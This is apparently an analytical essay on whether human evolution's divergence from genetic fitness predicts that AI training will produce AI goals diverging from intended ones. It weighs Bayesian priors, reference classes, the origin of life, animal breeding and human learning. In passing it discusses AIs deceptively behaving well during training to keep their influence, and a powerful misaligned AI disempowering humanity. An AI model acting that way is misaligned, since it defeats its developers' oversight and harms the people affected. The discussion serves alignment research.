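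Because human evolution shows that goals can diverge from what a process selected for, a developer who proposes to deploy a powerful AI on the grounds that it was rewarded for good behaviour must also argue that its goals did not diverge in this way. How much this matters depends on the stakes, because a 1% chance of failure is tolerable in a spelling checker but not in a system that could seize control of a country.

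### Existence proofs of good outcomes

The human case can also be used to prove that divergence can turn out well. Ecoffet and colleagues ask what evolution would look like if its purpose had been to produce a beneficial general intelligence. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet people came to care about love, justice, creativity and the flourishing of other creatures. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that a society that ruthlessly pursued reproduction would discard most of these things as inefficient, and that nearly everything of moral worth comes from people going beyond the incentives that produced them.

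If they are right, the human case also refutes the claim that divergence always produces goals without value. It suggests a more hopeful approach to AI, too. Every human value arose through a process that was not directed at producing it, so perhaps developers should study which kinds of divergence lead to values like ours, rather than try to prevent divergence altogether.

One weakness of this argument is that evolution shaped the people who are judging its results. They would probably have approved of whatever values it gave them. Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a story about intelligent birds that care deeply about having a prime number of stones in their nests, much as people care about not murdering each other. Those birds could also conclude that evolution had given them good values. A developer, by contrast, has to live with an AI's values without having been shaped by the process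 that produced them.

The human record is also mixed by human standards. Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries more people die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation, so desires that once served people well now harm them. The human feature Ecoffet and colleagues most admire is the ability to use reason to question inborn desires. That ability is alarming from a developer's point of view, because an AI that reflected on its training and decided to pursue something better might not choose what its developers would have chosen.

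Animal breeding avoids the problem of self-approval, since the breeder judges the result from outside. People bred wolves into friendly dogs, and researchers produced tame foxes in about 30 generations. Ecoffet and colleagues cite these successes alongside the "killer bees" that resulted from an attempt to increase honey production. But the tame foxes turned out roughly as the breeders intended, so they show that selection can work, not that divergence is harmless. In human evolution there was divergence, but there was no outside party whose wishes the result could satisfy or betray. Neither case shows a selection process that missed its criterion and still pleased the person running it. Turner's trash-collecting robot would be such a case, but it is hypothetical.

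Pointing to human kindness should change the views only of people who were sure that divergence means disaster. It offers little reassurance to anyone who already thought outcomes could go either way. For them, the open question is how much outcomes vary, which can't be learned from a single history. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if life's history ran again, human-level intelligence would probably not appear, and Ecoffet and colleagues describe the evidence on that claim as mixed. They propose testing it in simulation by running an open-ended search for a while, copying it, continuing the copies with different random numbers, and measuring how far apart they end up.

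## The case as evidence of how often divergence happens

If we could rerun evolution many times and keep the runs that produced a general intelligence, we could measure how often they ended in divergence. The likelihood reading depends on the same kind of rate for outer optimization in general, including AI training. Nobody knows that rate, and on Yudkowsky's way of counting, we have observed only one case, which diverged. We can estimate an unknown rate from a single observation, but the estimate depends heavily on what we believed beforehand.

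### Estimating a rate from one observation

Suppose a reader considers it equally likely that outer optimization produces divergence in 10%, 50% or 90% of cases. To update on the human case, the reader multiplies their belief in each rate by the rate itself, which is the chance that a single case diverges, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Belief in the three rates goes from one third each to about 7%, 33% and 60%. The reader's probability that the next case will diverge, which is the average of the three rates weighted by belief in them, rises from 50% to 71%.

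The true rate of divergence could be anything between 0 and 1, so statisticians usually spread belief over the whole range. A convenient way to do this is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. Its average is a/(a+b), and belief in a rate r is proportional to r^(a−1) × (1−r)^(b−1). Observing one divergent case, such as the human one, multiplies this expression by r, which raises a by 1. The new distribution is Beta(a+1, b), and its average is (a+1)/(a+b+1). In effect, a is a count of divergent cases and b is a count of cases in which the goals matched.

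When a and b are both 1, every rate of divergence is equally plausible at the start. This uniform prior leads to Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of another success at (s+1)/(n+2) after s successes in n trials. If a divergent case counts as a success, one divergent case in one trial gives a 2/3 chance that the next case will diverge. The prior counts as one divergent case and one matching case, so only one of the three cases behind that figure was observed.

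Other priors give other answers:

| Prior | Cases it is worth (a+b) | Estimate before | After the human case | After, if the case counts as 0.2 of a trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 50% | 67% | 55% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 1 | 50% | 75% | 58% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 10 | 10% | 18% | 12% |
| Beta(10, 10) | 20 | 50% | 52% | 50.5% |

The Jeffreys prior puts extra weight on rates near 0 and near 1. Beta(1, 9) suits someone who expects divergence about one time in ten and holds that view as firmly as if they had seen ten cases. Beta(10, 10) suits someone who is confident that the rate is near a half.

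For any Beta prior, the human case raises the estimate by (1−m)/(n+1), where m is the starting estimate and n is a+b. The uniform prior and Beta(10, 10) both start at 50%, but the human case adds 17 percentage points to the first and only 2 to the second, because the first prior is equivalent to 2 imaginary cases and the second to 20. All four readers saw the same case, yet their final estimates range from 18% to 75%. The reader who started at 10% is now at 18% and still expects the next case to turn out well.

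A statistician can avoid choosing a prior by asking which rates of divergence the observation rules out. By the usual convention, a rate is ruled out if it would produce a result like the one observed less than 5% of the time. If the rate is r, a single case diverges with probability r, so the human case rules out only rates below 5%. Rates of 6% and 100% both remain possible. Ruling out a rate of 50% would take five divergent cases in a row, and ruling out 90% would take 29.

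Even a correct calculation from one case can badly mislead. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) imagine Alice, who has spent her whole life in a jail cell. She knows she was born in Wales, but she has never learned how many people live in any country. If she starts with a uniform prior for Wales's share of the combined population of Wales and the United States, her birthplace raises the probability that Wales has more people from 1/2 to 3/4. Likewise, if a reader starts with a uniform prior for how often outer optimization produces divergence, the human case raises the probability that it does so most of the time from 1/2 to 3/4.

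Someone from Monaco, which has about four of every million people in the world, could use the same reasoning to conclude that Monaco probably has more people than the United States. Brewer and colleagues don't see this as a fault in the method, because any inference from data will sometimes go wrong and misleading data are improbable in advance. Alice could check her answer in an atlas, but we have no similar reference for optimizers that would show whether humans are a typical case or a rare one, like someone from Monaco.

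### Counting the case as less than a full trial

These calculations treat the human case and AI training as draws from the same population. Someone who thinks evolution is only partly relevant can count the human case as a fraction w of a trial, where w ranges from 0 (ignore the case) to 1 (count it in full). They multiply their belief in each rate r by r^w instead of r, and the new average is (a+w)/(a+b+w). With w = 0.2 and a uniform prior, the estimate becomes 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. The table's last column gives the estimates for the other priors, which also move little.

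Much of the disagreement over the argument is about the size of w. In the list on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky predicts that readers will "rationalize" reasons why the human case doesn't carry over, such as gradient descent having less of an information bottleneck than a genome. Since he counts only processes that produced a general intelligence, he in effect wants w close to 1 for human evolution and close to 0 for nearly everything else. But if the human case is used only as a sample, even w = 1 raises the estimate of a reader with a uniform prior to no more than 67%, and hardly changes that of a reader with a Beta(10, 10) prior.

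Brewer and colleagues make a point about Alice that gives the fraction w a firmer basis than taste. Her birth in Wales is direct evidence only about groups she belongs to, for example about what share of the United Kingdom is Welsh. It can change her beliefs about other groups only if she already thought they were connected to hers. Humans are products of outer optimization and natural selection, but not of gradient descent. What happened to them is therefore evidence about the rate of divergence in AI training only if the reader believes that the rates under natural selection and gradient descent tend to be high or low together.

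Suppose a reader has a uniform prior for each of these rates, with a correlation of 0.2 between the two beliefs. The human case then moves the estimate for AI by a fifth of the full 17 points, from 50% to about 53%. If the correlation is zero, the estimate doesn't change. So anyone defending a high value of w has to give reasons to think that what raises the rate in one process also raises it in the other.

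The choice of reference class can't settle how often divergence happens in AI. Brewer and colleagues argue that enlarging the class doesn't change conclusions of this kind once it is large enough for the question. If Alice wants to know what share of the United Kingdom is Welsh, a class smaller than the United Kingdom gives her a wrong answer. A class of only evolved species is likewise too small for a question about AI. A class that includes both evolved species and AIs is large enough, but grouping them together doesn't show that they have similar rates of divergence.

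### When one instance is enough

Scientists often generalize from a single instance with complete confidence. John Stuart Mill discusses this in *A System of Logic*. When a chemist known for accuracy reports the properties of a new substance, other scientists accept that every sample will have them, and would repeat the experiment only to check that it was done properly. Yet all the black crows ever seen would not outweigh one reliable witness who reported catching a grey one. Mill asked why one instance is sometimes enough when thousands of agreeing instances sometimes count for very little, and wrote that whoever could answer this "knows more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients".

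Norton (2003) answers this in *A Material Theory of Induction* by comparing two inferences. Some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. The inferences have the same form, but only the one about bismuth is good. Norton argues that this is because samples of an element are generally alike in their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for many different mixtures of hydrocarbons. A fact about elements permits the bismuth inference, and no rule of logic could replace it. Even this fact has exceptions, since sulfur comes in several forms with different melting points.

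Laplace made a similar point about his own rule. He thought that someone who understood why the sun rises should be much more confident that it will rise tomorrow than a count of past sunrises would justify.

A Beta prior can also represent known uniformity. Before anyone melts a piece of bismuth, a chemist might think it equally likely that the metal melts below 300°C and that it doesn't, while being nearly certain that all samples will behave alike. The chemist's prior for the share of samples that melt below 300°C is then concentrated near 0 and 1, with almost nothing between. Beta(0.05, 0.05) has that shape, and seeing one sample melt below 300°C raises the probability that the next one will from 50% to 95%. As a and b shrink towards zero, the distribution approaches the Haldane prior, under which a single observation would make the chemist certain how the other samples behave.

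Kipping (2020) explains in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* why such a prior can be reasonable for life on other planets. Either hardly any suitable planets produce life or nearly all do, because it would be odd if the laws of nature were tuned so that about half did.

The human case would likewise be very strong evidence if we knew that outer optimization either nearly always produces divergence or hardly ever does. But "outer optimization" seems more like "wax" than like "bismuth", because it groups together processes that improve a score, and these can differ in almost everything else. For example, breeding foxes for tameness produced tame foxes, while human evolution produced people who use contraception.

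Yudkowsky's narrower class, outer optimization that produced a general intelligence, might be more uniform, but it has only one known member, so nobody has been able to check whether its members resemble one another. Chemists had examined many samples of many elements before they trusted a single sample of a new one. Norton also warns against simply adding the word "uniform" to the description of a class. Unless some particular fact supports it, the word means only that generalizing from the class works, which is what is in doubt.

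The cases must also be alike in the property that produces the result. All samples of bismuth have the same melting point because they are the same element, even though their shapes and locations differ. If human goals diverged from fitness because selection had to pass everything through a small genome, human evolution would be a good sample of processes with that bottleneck, but AI training wouldn't be one of them. If they diverged because selection scored only behaviour, and only in the conditions that ancestors happened to meet, AI training may well belong to the same class as human evolution.

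Yudkowsky proposes as the shared property that a limited search finds solutions with divergent goals first. If we knew this was true of every such search, we could draw a conclusion about AI from it directly, and the human case would add very little. We learn most from a single case when we know that all the cases are alike but don't know what they are like. A chemist who knows that all samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature, but not what it is, can find out by melting one. Neither side in this debate claims to have that kind of knowledge about searches.

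*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* defends Norton's theory but describes what may be the most promising objection to it, from Thomas Kelly and Richard Dawid. They argue that people seem to make some perfectly good inferences without knowing any facts of the kind Norton requires. If they are right, we might reasonably learn something from the human case without knowing of any uniformity among optimizers. By the Beta calculation, that could amount to between 2 and 25 points for the priors in the table. Norton would not accept that the calculation removes the need for facts, since he thinks Bayesian methods, like other general templates, work only where suitable facts support them. Here those facts would have to inform the choice of a and b.

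### The origin of life

Astrobiologists face almost the same problem. Earth is the only planet known to have life, and life appeared there within a few hundred million years of the planet becoming habitable. Many people have concluded from this that life starts easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, examined how strongly the early start supports that conclusion.

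They assumed that life has a constant chance per billion years, λ, of arising on a young planet like Earth. They also allowed for a selection effect. Life on Earth took nearly four billion years to produce creatures who could ask how life began. If it always takes about that long, anyone asking must live on a planet where life started early, however rarely life starts at all. So the relevant probability is the chance that life arises as early as it did on Earth, given that it arises early enough for somebody to be asking by now. This is (1 − e^(−λt)) / (1 − e^(−λu)), where t is the time life took to arise on Earth and u is the longest it could have taken for somebody to be asking by now.

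With optimistic values, 0.2 billion years for t and 3 billion for u, the early start is about 15 times as probable if λ is very high as if it is very low. With conservative values, 0.8 and 0.9 billion, it is only 1.1 times as probable. Spiegel and Turner then tried three priors with the optimistic values. One treated all values of λ up to 1,000 as equally likely and led to the conclusion that life starts easily. Another treated all average waiting times as equally likely and led to the conclusion that life hardly ever starts. Both conclusions came almost entirely from the priors.

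The prior that Spiegel and Turner preferred treats every order of magnitude of λ as equally likely, from one start of life per trillion years to a thousand per billion years. With this prior, the evidence lowered the probability that λ is below one per billion years from 50% to 12%. But the lower they set the minimum rate, the more probable it remained that life is extremely rare. They also showed that an earlier, more optimistic analysis by Lineweaver and Davis had assumed a uniform prior without stating it, and that this assumption accounted for most of its conclusion.

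The same difficulty arises in choosing an unbiased starting point for the rate of divergence. Treating all percentages as equally likely gives a rate below 1 in 100 only a 1% chance. A reader who instead treats all orders of magnitude between 1 in 10,000 and 1 as equally likely starts with an estimate of 11%. The human case raises that estimate to 50%, a far bigger change than any in the table. So a single case can move an estimate a long way if the prior is vague enough. But a prior can be vague in several ways, and the human case gives no reason to prefer one over another.

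Later writers have drawn stronger conclusions from Earth's history than Spiegel and Turner did. Kipping compared only the two extremes, in which life starts either very quickly or very slowly, and treated the time needed for intelligence to evolve as a further unknown. This gives odds of at least T/(2t) in favour of a quick start, where T is how long Earth stays habitable and t is the time before the first sign of life. Dating the first life by the oldest undisputed fossils gives odds of nearly 3 to 1, and dating it by disputed chemical traces in older rock gives about 9 to 1. He also found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence would rarely evolve again.

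Five years later, researchers had a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things lived 4.2 billion years ago. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, put this date into the formula and got 13 to 1 in favor of life starting quickly, which passes the usual 10 to 1 threshold for strong evidence. He cautions that the date may not hold up and that planets like the early Earth may be rare.

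*Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) sums up Kipping's earlier work as narrowing the uncertainty without removing it, and Brewer and colleagues still conclude that life's early start doesn't rule out pessimistic possibilities. These conclusions are compatible with odds of 13 to 1, because someone who began by thinking a slow start 100 times as likely as a quick one would still think it nearly 8 times as likely after seeing Kipping's evidence.

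Earth is still the only known example of a planet with life, but it became stronger evidence about how often life arises as geologists and biologists better measured when life began here. The bare fact that humans diverged from fitness includes no similar detail to measure. The wider human record does, including when people's desires stopped serving fitness and by how much, but using it means estimating something other than a simple rate of divergence.

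A similar selection effect may apply here, because the people debating whether evolution produced divergent goals belong to the species they are judging. Suppose a species whose members cared only about spreading their genes were a tenth as likely as a divergent species to hold such debates. If 90% of intelligent species were divergent, 99% of those holding the debate would be. If only 10% were divergent, the figure would still be 53%. We would then be less than twice as likely to find ourselves divergent at the high rate as at the low one, compared with nine times as likely without the effect. This is speculative, since a species that cared only about its genes might find science and argument just as useful.

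*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) rejects this kind of correction in the case of life. It argues that because everyone already knew Earth has life, the probabilities should be calculated as they stood before life began, when Earth was a typical lifeless planet. On that basis it finds odds of more than 10 to 1 for a quick start. It agrees that the mere presence of life here shows only that the probability of life starting isn't zero.

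Applying the same remedy to divergence would mean working out what a reasonable person would have expected of natural selection before humans existed. Nobody has ever held such a prior, because everyone who thinks about the question already knows how humans turned out.

Spiegel and Turner thought the most useful discovery would be life that began independently of ours, whether on Mars, on a planet of another star or even on Earth. We had to find ourselves on a planet where life began, but our existence didn't require it to begin a second time, so the selection effect would not apply to a second case. They calculated that finding independent life on Mars would sharply reduce the probability of very low values of λ. Anyone estimating the rate of divergence would similarly learn most from a second case whose outcome nobody's existence depended on.

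## Which other cases should be counted

Candidates for a second case of outer optimization are easy to find. Natural selection has shaped millions of species besides ours. Children's brains learn from reward, and people have bred animals for particular traits for thousands of years. How many of these should be counted with human evolution depends on the reference class, and statisticians have no general rule for choosing one.

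Suppose a surgeon has done an operation 400 times, and 380 patients recovered. Twenty of the patients were over eighty, and 14 of those recovered. Only one of the twenty had diabetes, and she died. A diabetic woman of 83 now asks about her chances. She belongs to all three groups, which had recovery rates of 95%, 70% and 0%. The smallest group resembles her most but has only one member, and most patients in the largest were much healthier than she is. To combine the figures sensibly, the surgeon has to know how age and diabetes affect healing, and these counts aren't enough to work that out.

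### Yudkowsky's class of one

Yudkowsky's class is the equivalent of the elderly diabetics. In the list on MIRI's website, he describes readers who rely heavily on cases in which nobody has seen an outer process produce a general intelligence, and who give little weight to "our one data point actually featuring the phenomenon in question". These readers believe they are taking an outside view, which is an estimate based on how often something happened in similar cases. Yudkowsky answers that they needed a theory to decide which cases are similar, and that this theory is an inside view, which comes from reasoning about the details of the case at hand.

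Yudkowsky is right about that, but the same is true of his own class. Human evolution has many features besides producing a general intelligence. It worked on animals that reproduce sexually and live in small groups, and nobody supervised it. The class "outer optimization that nobody supervised" contains human evolution and excludes AI training. To prefer his class to that one, he needs a reason to think that generality matters more than supervision.

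He has reasons to think that evidence from simpler systems misses the cases that matter. Abilities learned for one purpose carry over to others, so a program that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He believes that complicated thinking machines work because of a fairly simple common core, which is why brains shaped by hunting and gathering could plan a Moon landing. He believes that no comparably simple core exists for having the right goals. He also expects some problems to appear only in very capable systems, such as an AI deliberately behaving well to deceive its developers. If that problem appears about as early as the average one, roughly half of the problems of superintelligence will first appear after it.

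The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputes this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that researchers can study deceptive behaviour before it becomes dangerous, and that no foreseeable way of building AI requires a sudden leap from low intelligence to high. In his view, developers can keep training a system while its intelligence gradually increases. If he is right, simpler cases are the early part of a continuous series, and leaving them out discards most of the data. Yudkowsky's view implies a break in the series, with humans as the only example after it.

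Yudkowsky adds that readers should be especially sceptical of someone who ignores the human case and doesn't name equally lethal things that will go wrong instead. This has some merit as a way of spotting wishful thinking, but it is a poor rule for choosing data because it makes a case more credible the more alarming it is.

The class may also have grown since he wrote the list in 2022. AI models have become much more general, so trained networks now arguably belong in the class, and tests of their behaviour are more direct evidence than anything in biology.

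### Other species

The millions of other species suggest a rate of divergence near 100% or near zero, depending on which outcome we count. If we count what animals pursue, every species diverges, because no other animal has the concept of genetic fitness. A newly hatched sea turtle, for example, crawls towards the brightest part of the horizon. For millions of years that took it to the sea, but on a built-up coast it can lead the turtle inland towards hotel lights. If we count how well animals' desires serve their fitness, hardly any species diverges in the surroundings that shaped it.

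Yudkowsky has a good reason to set this class aside. Animals' desires stay close to fitness partly because animals have so few ways to satisfy them. People, unlike turtles, changed their own surroundings until they could have sweetness without calories and sex without children. An AI with much greater abilities than it had in training might do something similar, and no other species can show what happens then.

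Counting each species as a separate case also overstates the evidence. Wolves, whales and humans all inherited hunger, pain and care for their young from the same early mammals, so they are not fully independent cases. Octopuses are a better second case. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, before either line had a complicated brain, and they evolved their problem-solving ability independently. An octopus mother typically stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. Her motive to guard them seems to serve fitness very closely, though few people would call an octopus a general intelligence.

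Other species are evidence against the idea that outer optimization tends to produce kindness. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that most evolved organisms lack the human capacity for friendship and honesty. Male lions routinely kill cubs fathered by other males, which lets them father more of their own.

### What people learn in a lifetime

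Some alignment researchers think the most useful class of cases contains every person who has ever lived. A child's brain learns partly from reward. Sugar, warmth and approval strengthen whatever the child was doing at the time, and pain discourages it. The genome sets up the wiring that determines what feels rewarding, but it can't specify most of what a person ends up caring about, such as their grandmother.

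Their argument for this class matches the parts of a person to the parts of an AI differently than Yudkowsky does. The genome corresponds to the training code, which sets up the learning process. The connections between brain cells correspond to the weights, where learning accumulates, and the firing of those cells corresponds to the numbers that pass through a network while it handles one input. On this pairing, natural selection adjusted only the process that forms values, and each child goes through that process from the start. A child's development is therefore a closer match to AI training than the evolution of the species is.

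The pairing also casts doubt on the usual story about the savanna and the modern city. Developers want to know how a model will behave if conditions change after training. But modern people grew up in the city rather than moving there from the savanna, which is more like training a fresh copy of the network on different data. Two networks trained on different data will usually differ more than one network does between two situations, so the story would make trained AIs look less stable than they are.

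I think a defender of the story could reasonably reply that this objection is only partly successful, because the reward wiring changed little between the savanna and the city. If that wiring is what selection trained, then it was exposed to new conditions, and junk food is one of the results. Some people also went through the change as adults. Many early users of the contraceptive pill, which went on sale in 1960, had grown up without it.

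How we judge the outcome of human learning depends, as it does for other species, on what we count as the training objective. If it is the brain's reward signal, nearly everyone diverges from it. Few people would agree to have a machine stimulate their reward circuits for the rest of their lives if it meant losing their family. They value the people and activities that brought the reward. For example, when someone eats ice cream, the brain rewards it, and from then on the person wants more ice cream. Researchers who favour this class of cases conclude that developers should avoid rewarding an AI for things they don't want it to do. They admit that this is difficult in practice, especially when the reward comes from a trained network whose judgments nobody fully understands.

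Billions of people all share one basic design, so they count as far fewer independent cases. If any two cases have a correlation of ρ because of what they share, then n cases count as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Eight billion people would count as about ten independent cases if ρ were 0.1, and about two if it were 0.5. Here ρ is the share of the variation among possible learners that comes from their design rather than their individual histories. Nobody knows its value, because we can observe only one design of this kind.

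Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to think that the design matters a great deal. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, also from the book's supplement, they guess that people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe because our ancestors predicted one another by using their own brains as a model. In doing so, our ancestors came to feel some of what they imagined. This shortcut works only between similar brains. An AI doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of raising an AI like a child because the effects of an upbringing depend on the brain that receives it.

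People in one society also learn the same ideas, so there are even fewer independent cases. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the belief that God made all human beings helped end most slavery, and that this belief spread partly because it obliged Christians to send out missionaries. They would like to think that people would have reached the same conclusion in some other way, but they don't find that in the historical record.

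People's shared brain design matters less if we want to know what causes good values rather than how often they arise, because comparing people with the same basic brain is a good way to find out what difference an upbringing makes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people differ a lot in their values, and call this "a bad sign" from the viewpoint of an engineer who wants repeatable results. An optimist can answer that the kindest person in a thousand has the same basic design as everyone else. Picking one person in a thousand takes only about ten halvings of the group, which is very little selection compared with what goes into training an AI. If so little selection makes so much difference, developers might be able to push much further in the same direction. Both points seem fair, because variation is useful to developers who know what causes it but a hazard to those who don't.

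Most people have also lived among others roughly as strong as themselves, which gave them practical reasons to be considerate. The few who held nearly unlimited power are probably a better guide to a very powerful AI, and their record is much worse.

### Breeding animals on purpose

Christiano thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can deliberately shape the training. He considers animal breeding a better analogy, and writes that it "seems to suggest a different and much more tentative conclusion". He thinks that humans bred to be friendly and corrigible, meaning willing to let others correct them, would quite likely be so across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it would plausibly break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities.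 He gives little argument for this judgment, though, and the same post begins by agreeing that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity.

Human evolution is like training an AI without trying to prevent its goals from diverging from the intended ones, so it can't show how well precautions work. A dog breeder who wants to know whether a dog is gentle or merely afraid of its owner can watch how it treats a stranger while the owner is away. AI developers can likewise create situations in which the goal they want and a likely substitute would lead to different actions, or in which the AI has reason to think that nobody is watching. Developers may also be aiming for something easier to instill, just as breeding an animal to be docile is probably easier than breeding it to care about something as abstract as fitness.

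*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a 2026 forum post, develops the comparison with dog breeding. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and seeing a human face makes them release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and most of those that do were bred for aggression. According to the post, growing children resemble gradient descent more closely in one respect, since both involve many small, targeted adjustments. But breeders and AI developers choose what to reward, while nobody chooses what a child's brain finds rewarding, and it can feel good to humiliate or hit someone.

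Its author is less sure what very intelligent dogs would do. They might love their owners and still decide to replace humans with better ones who never tired of playing with them. The post also warns against putting too much effort into finding the best analogy, since none can replace studying gradient descent itself.

Simplicia, the optimist in *The Standard Analogy*, is more confident. She expects dogs bred for both loyalty and intelligence to remain approximately loyal as they became smarter than us, and to give people a share in their star empire. Doomimir replies with two breeding programmes that went wrong. Selecting insects for small populations produced insects that ate larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced bullies that made their neighbours lay fewer.

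Both examples come from real research. The insects were flour beetles. Michael Wade chose whole groups of them as parents by group size, favouring large groups in one line and small groups in another. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, groups averaged 178 beetles in the first line and 20 in the second. By Wade's criterion, this was a great success. Only the way the groups reached these sizes would have surprised someone who expected restraint.

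The hens illustrate a different problem, which Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014) explain in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. A hen's genes affect her own performance and that of her cage mates. If D is the effect on herself and S the effect on each cage mate, then in a cage of n birds her genes contribute D + (n − 1)S in total. Suppose an aggressive hen's genes make her lay 6 more eggs a year and make each of her three cage mates lay 3 fewer. She is the best layer in the cage, so a breeder who picks the best individual layers will pick her, even though her total contribution is 6 − 9 = −3 eggs a year.

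More generally, when cage mates are unrelated, selecting the best individuals raises the average if Var(D) + (n − 1)Cov(D, S) is positive and lowers it if the sum is negative. The first term measures how much hens differ in their effect on themselves. The second is negative if the hens that do best for themselves tend to harm the others. If the covariance is minus one tenth of the variance, the sum is 0.7 times the variance for a cage of four, so the flock improves. For a group of 16 it is −0.5 times the variance, so the flock gets worse. Ellen and colleagues report that researchers who selected individual quail for body weight in groups of 16 saw a slight decline in weight. In flour beetles, individual selection for larger populations led to smaller ones.

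Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reported a remedy. Starting in 1982, he housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. A family of bullies would now do badly as a group. The share of hens that died each year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth.

In these experiments, the breeder scored the wrong thing and the animals became very good at it, whereas humans ended up with goals that differ from what evolution scored. Either would be bad for an AI developer, but the hens are evidence about choosing a training objective and provide little evidence about how often inner goals diverge from one. They also show how much breeders rely on second attempts, since Muir could change his criterion after counting dead hens. Yudkowsky's central worry is that a sufficiently powerful AI with the wrong goals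 would leave nobody to try again.

There are other reasons not to rely too heavily on the breeding record. Simplicia herself points out that breeding works only with traits that already exist in the wild population, and wolves were social animals long before people kept them. We also hear more about dogs than about the animals that people failed to domesticate, such as zebras. Selection can also change traits that nobody is checking. Breeders who wanted flat-faced pugs produced dogs that struggle to breathe.

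Perhaps the most serious difference between dog breeding and AI training is that dogs don't understand that they are being bred, so they don't behave well in order to be allowed to have puppies. Christiano accepts that, above some level of ability, AIs with many different motives would all do well in training, because doing well lets them keep their influence over the world.

How far breeding offsets the human case depends on how much weight a reader gives the breeding programmes. If a reader starts with a uniform prior, counts the human case in full, and counts each of three successful breeding programmes as a third of a case, the counting formula gives 50%, the same as the reader's starting estimate.

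### Running evolution again

Yudkowsky and Soares also write that running evolution twice from around the jellyfish stage would "almost certainly not" give the same results, though nobody can observe such reruns. They use this claim to argue that AI training won't reproduce human friendship. It is less obvious what the claim implies about the rate of divergence.

In one way, the evolution of human goals supports a high rate of divergence. If training could produce any of a thousand goals with equal probability, and only one matched the training objective, about 999 in every 1,000 runs would diverge. This is like rolling a thousand-sided die and hoping for a 1. But someone who knew how many sides the die had would expect a miss before the first roll, so seeing a 417 would add almost no evidence. The argument also assumes that all the goals are equally likely, while AI developers spend most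 of their effort making the intended goal more likely.

In another way the claim weakens the estimate, because other runs of evolution might have produced goals closer to fitness. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Such aliens might instinctively recognize that one individual shares 50% of their ancestry and another 12.5%, and might form alliances only on the basis of kinship or explicit agreement. They would want something much closer to inclusive genetic fitness than people do. If evolution could easily have produced them, human goals may be unusually far from fitness.

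It also matters which goals would change. Octopuses and birds both guard their eggs, although their common ancestor was a simple creature that almost certainly didn't. Hunger, fear and care for the young might therefore recur in most reruns of evolution, while romantic love and a sense of humour might not. The more the details of our goals depend on accident, the less we can learn from the human case about the particular goals an AI will have. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to accept this for kindness. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think an AI is much less likely to care.

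### Who is around to count

Our own existence doesn't show how often intelligence evolves, because we couldn't ask the question unless it had evolved in us. The exception is if we adopt a rule that favours hypotheses with more observers. The same selection effect complicates estimates about the origin of life, and it undermines the argument some people make that engineers can build intelligence because a blind process did. Octopuses and crows are better evidence, since we would be here to ask even if they had never become clever.

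Yudkowsky's argument is less exposed to this problem because it is about what happens once a general intelligence exists, and any observer is bound to see that one does. If nine in ten general intelligences have divergent goals, then so will nine in ten of the species that ask the question, as long as a species' goals don't affect whether it gets to ask.

A species' goals could affect its survival as well as its interest in the debate. A species whose desires led it badly astray might die out before it discovered biology, in which case ours would be one of the milder cases. Timing, on the other hand, makes the divergence look more severe. Nobody could ask whether people's goals match their genetic fitness until biologists had worked out what fitness is, which happened at about the time reliable contraception became widespread. An observer 20,000 years ago would have found that human desires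 served fitness rather well. Neither effect gives much reason to doubt that people's goals differ from fitness.

| Class | Number of cases | Outcome | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer optimization that produced a general intelligence | One, or more if trained AI models qualify | Divergence, if fitness was the training objective | Too small to show whether its members resemble one another |
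| Other species | Millions, but with shared ancestors | All diverge in what they pursue, and hardly any in how well their desires serve fitness in their natural surroundings | No other species is a general intelligence that can remake its surroundings |
| Individual human learning | Billions of people, perhaps worth only a handful of independent cases | People value what brought them reward more than the reward itself, and differ widely in how they treat others | One shared brain design, which AIs lack |
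| Selective breeding | Dozens of domesticated species and some experiments | Usually close to what the breeder scored, with side effects, and sometimes the reverse of what the breeder wanted | The animals can't understand the programme, and breeders can try again |
| Repeated runs of evolution | None observed | Probably different goals each time, at an unknown distance from fitness | Entirely hypothetical |

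## The case as an illustration of a mechanism

Disputes over which cases to count are about which resemblances matter, and counting cases can't settle that. The mechanism reading starts from one resemblance, a cause of divergence that its defenders see in both human evolution and AI training. The number of cases then matters much less. If a frayed cable burned down a theatre, a hospital manager has good reason to inspect the hospital's cables, whether or not theatres and hospitals belong in one reference class.

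The defender of such an argument has to do four things:

1. Name the feature precisely enough for other people to check whether it is present.
2. Show that it helped to make human goals diverge from fitness.
3. Show that AI training has it.
4. Show that nothing else in AI training cancels its effect.

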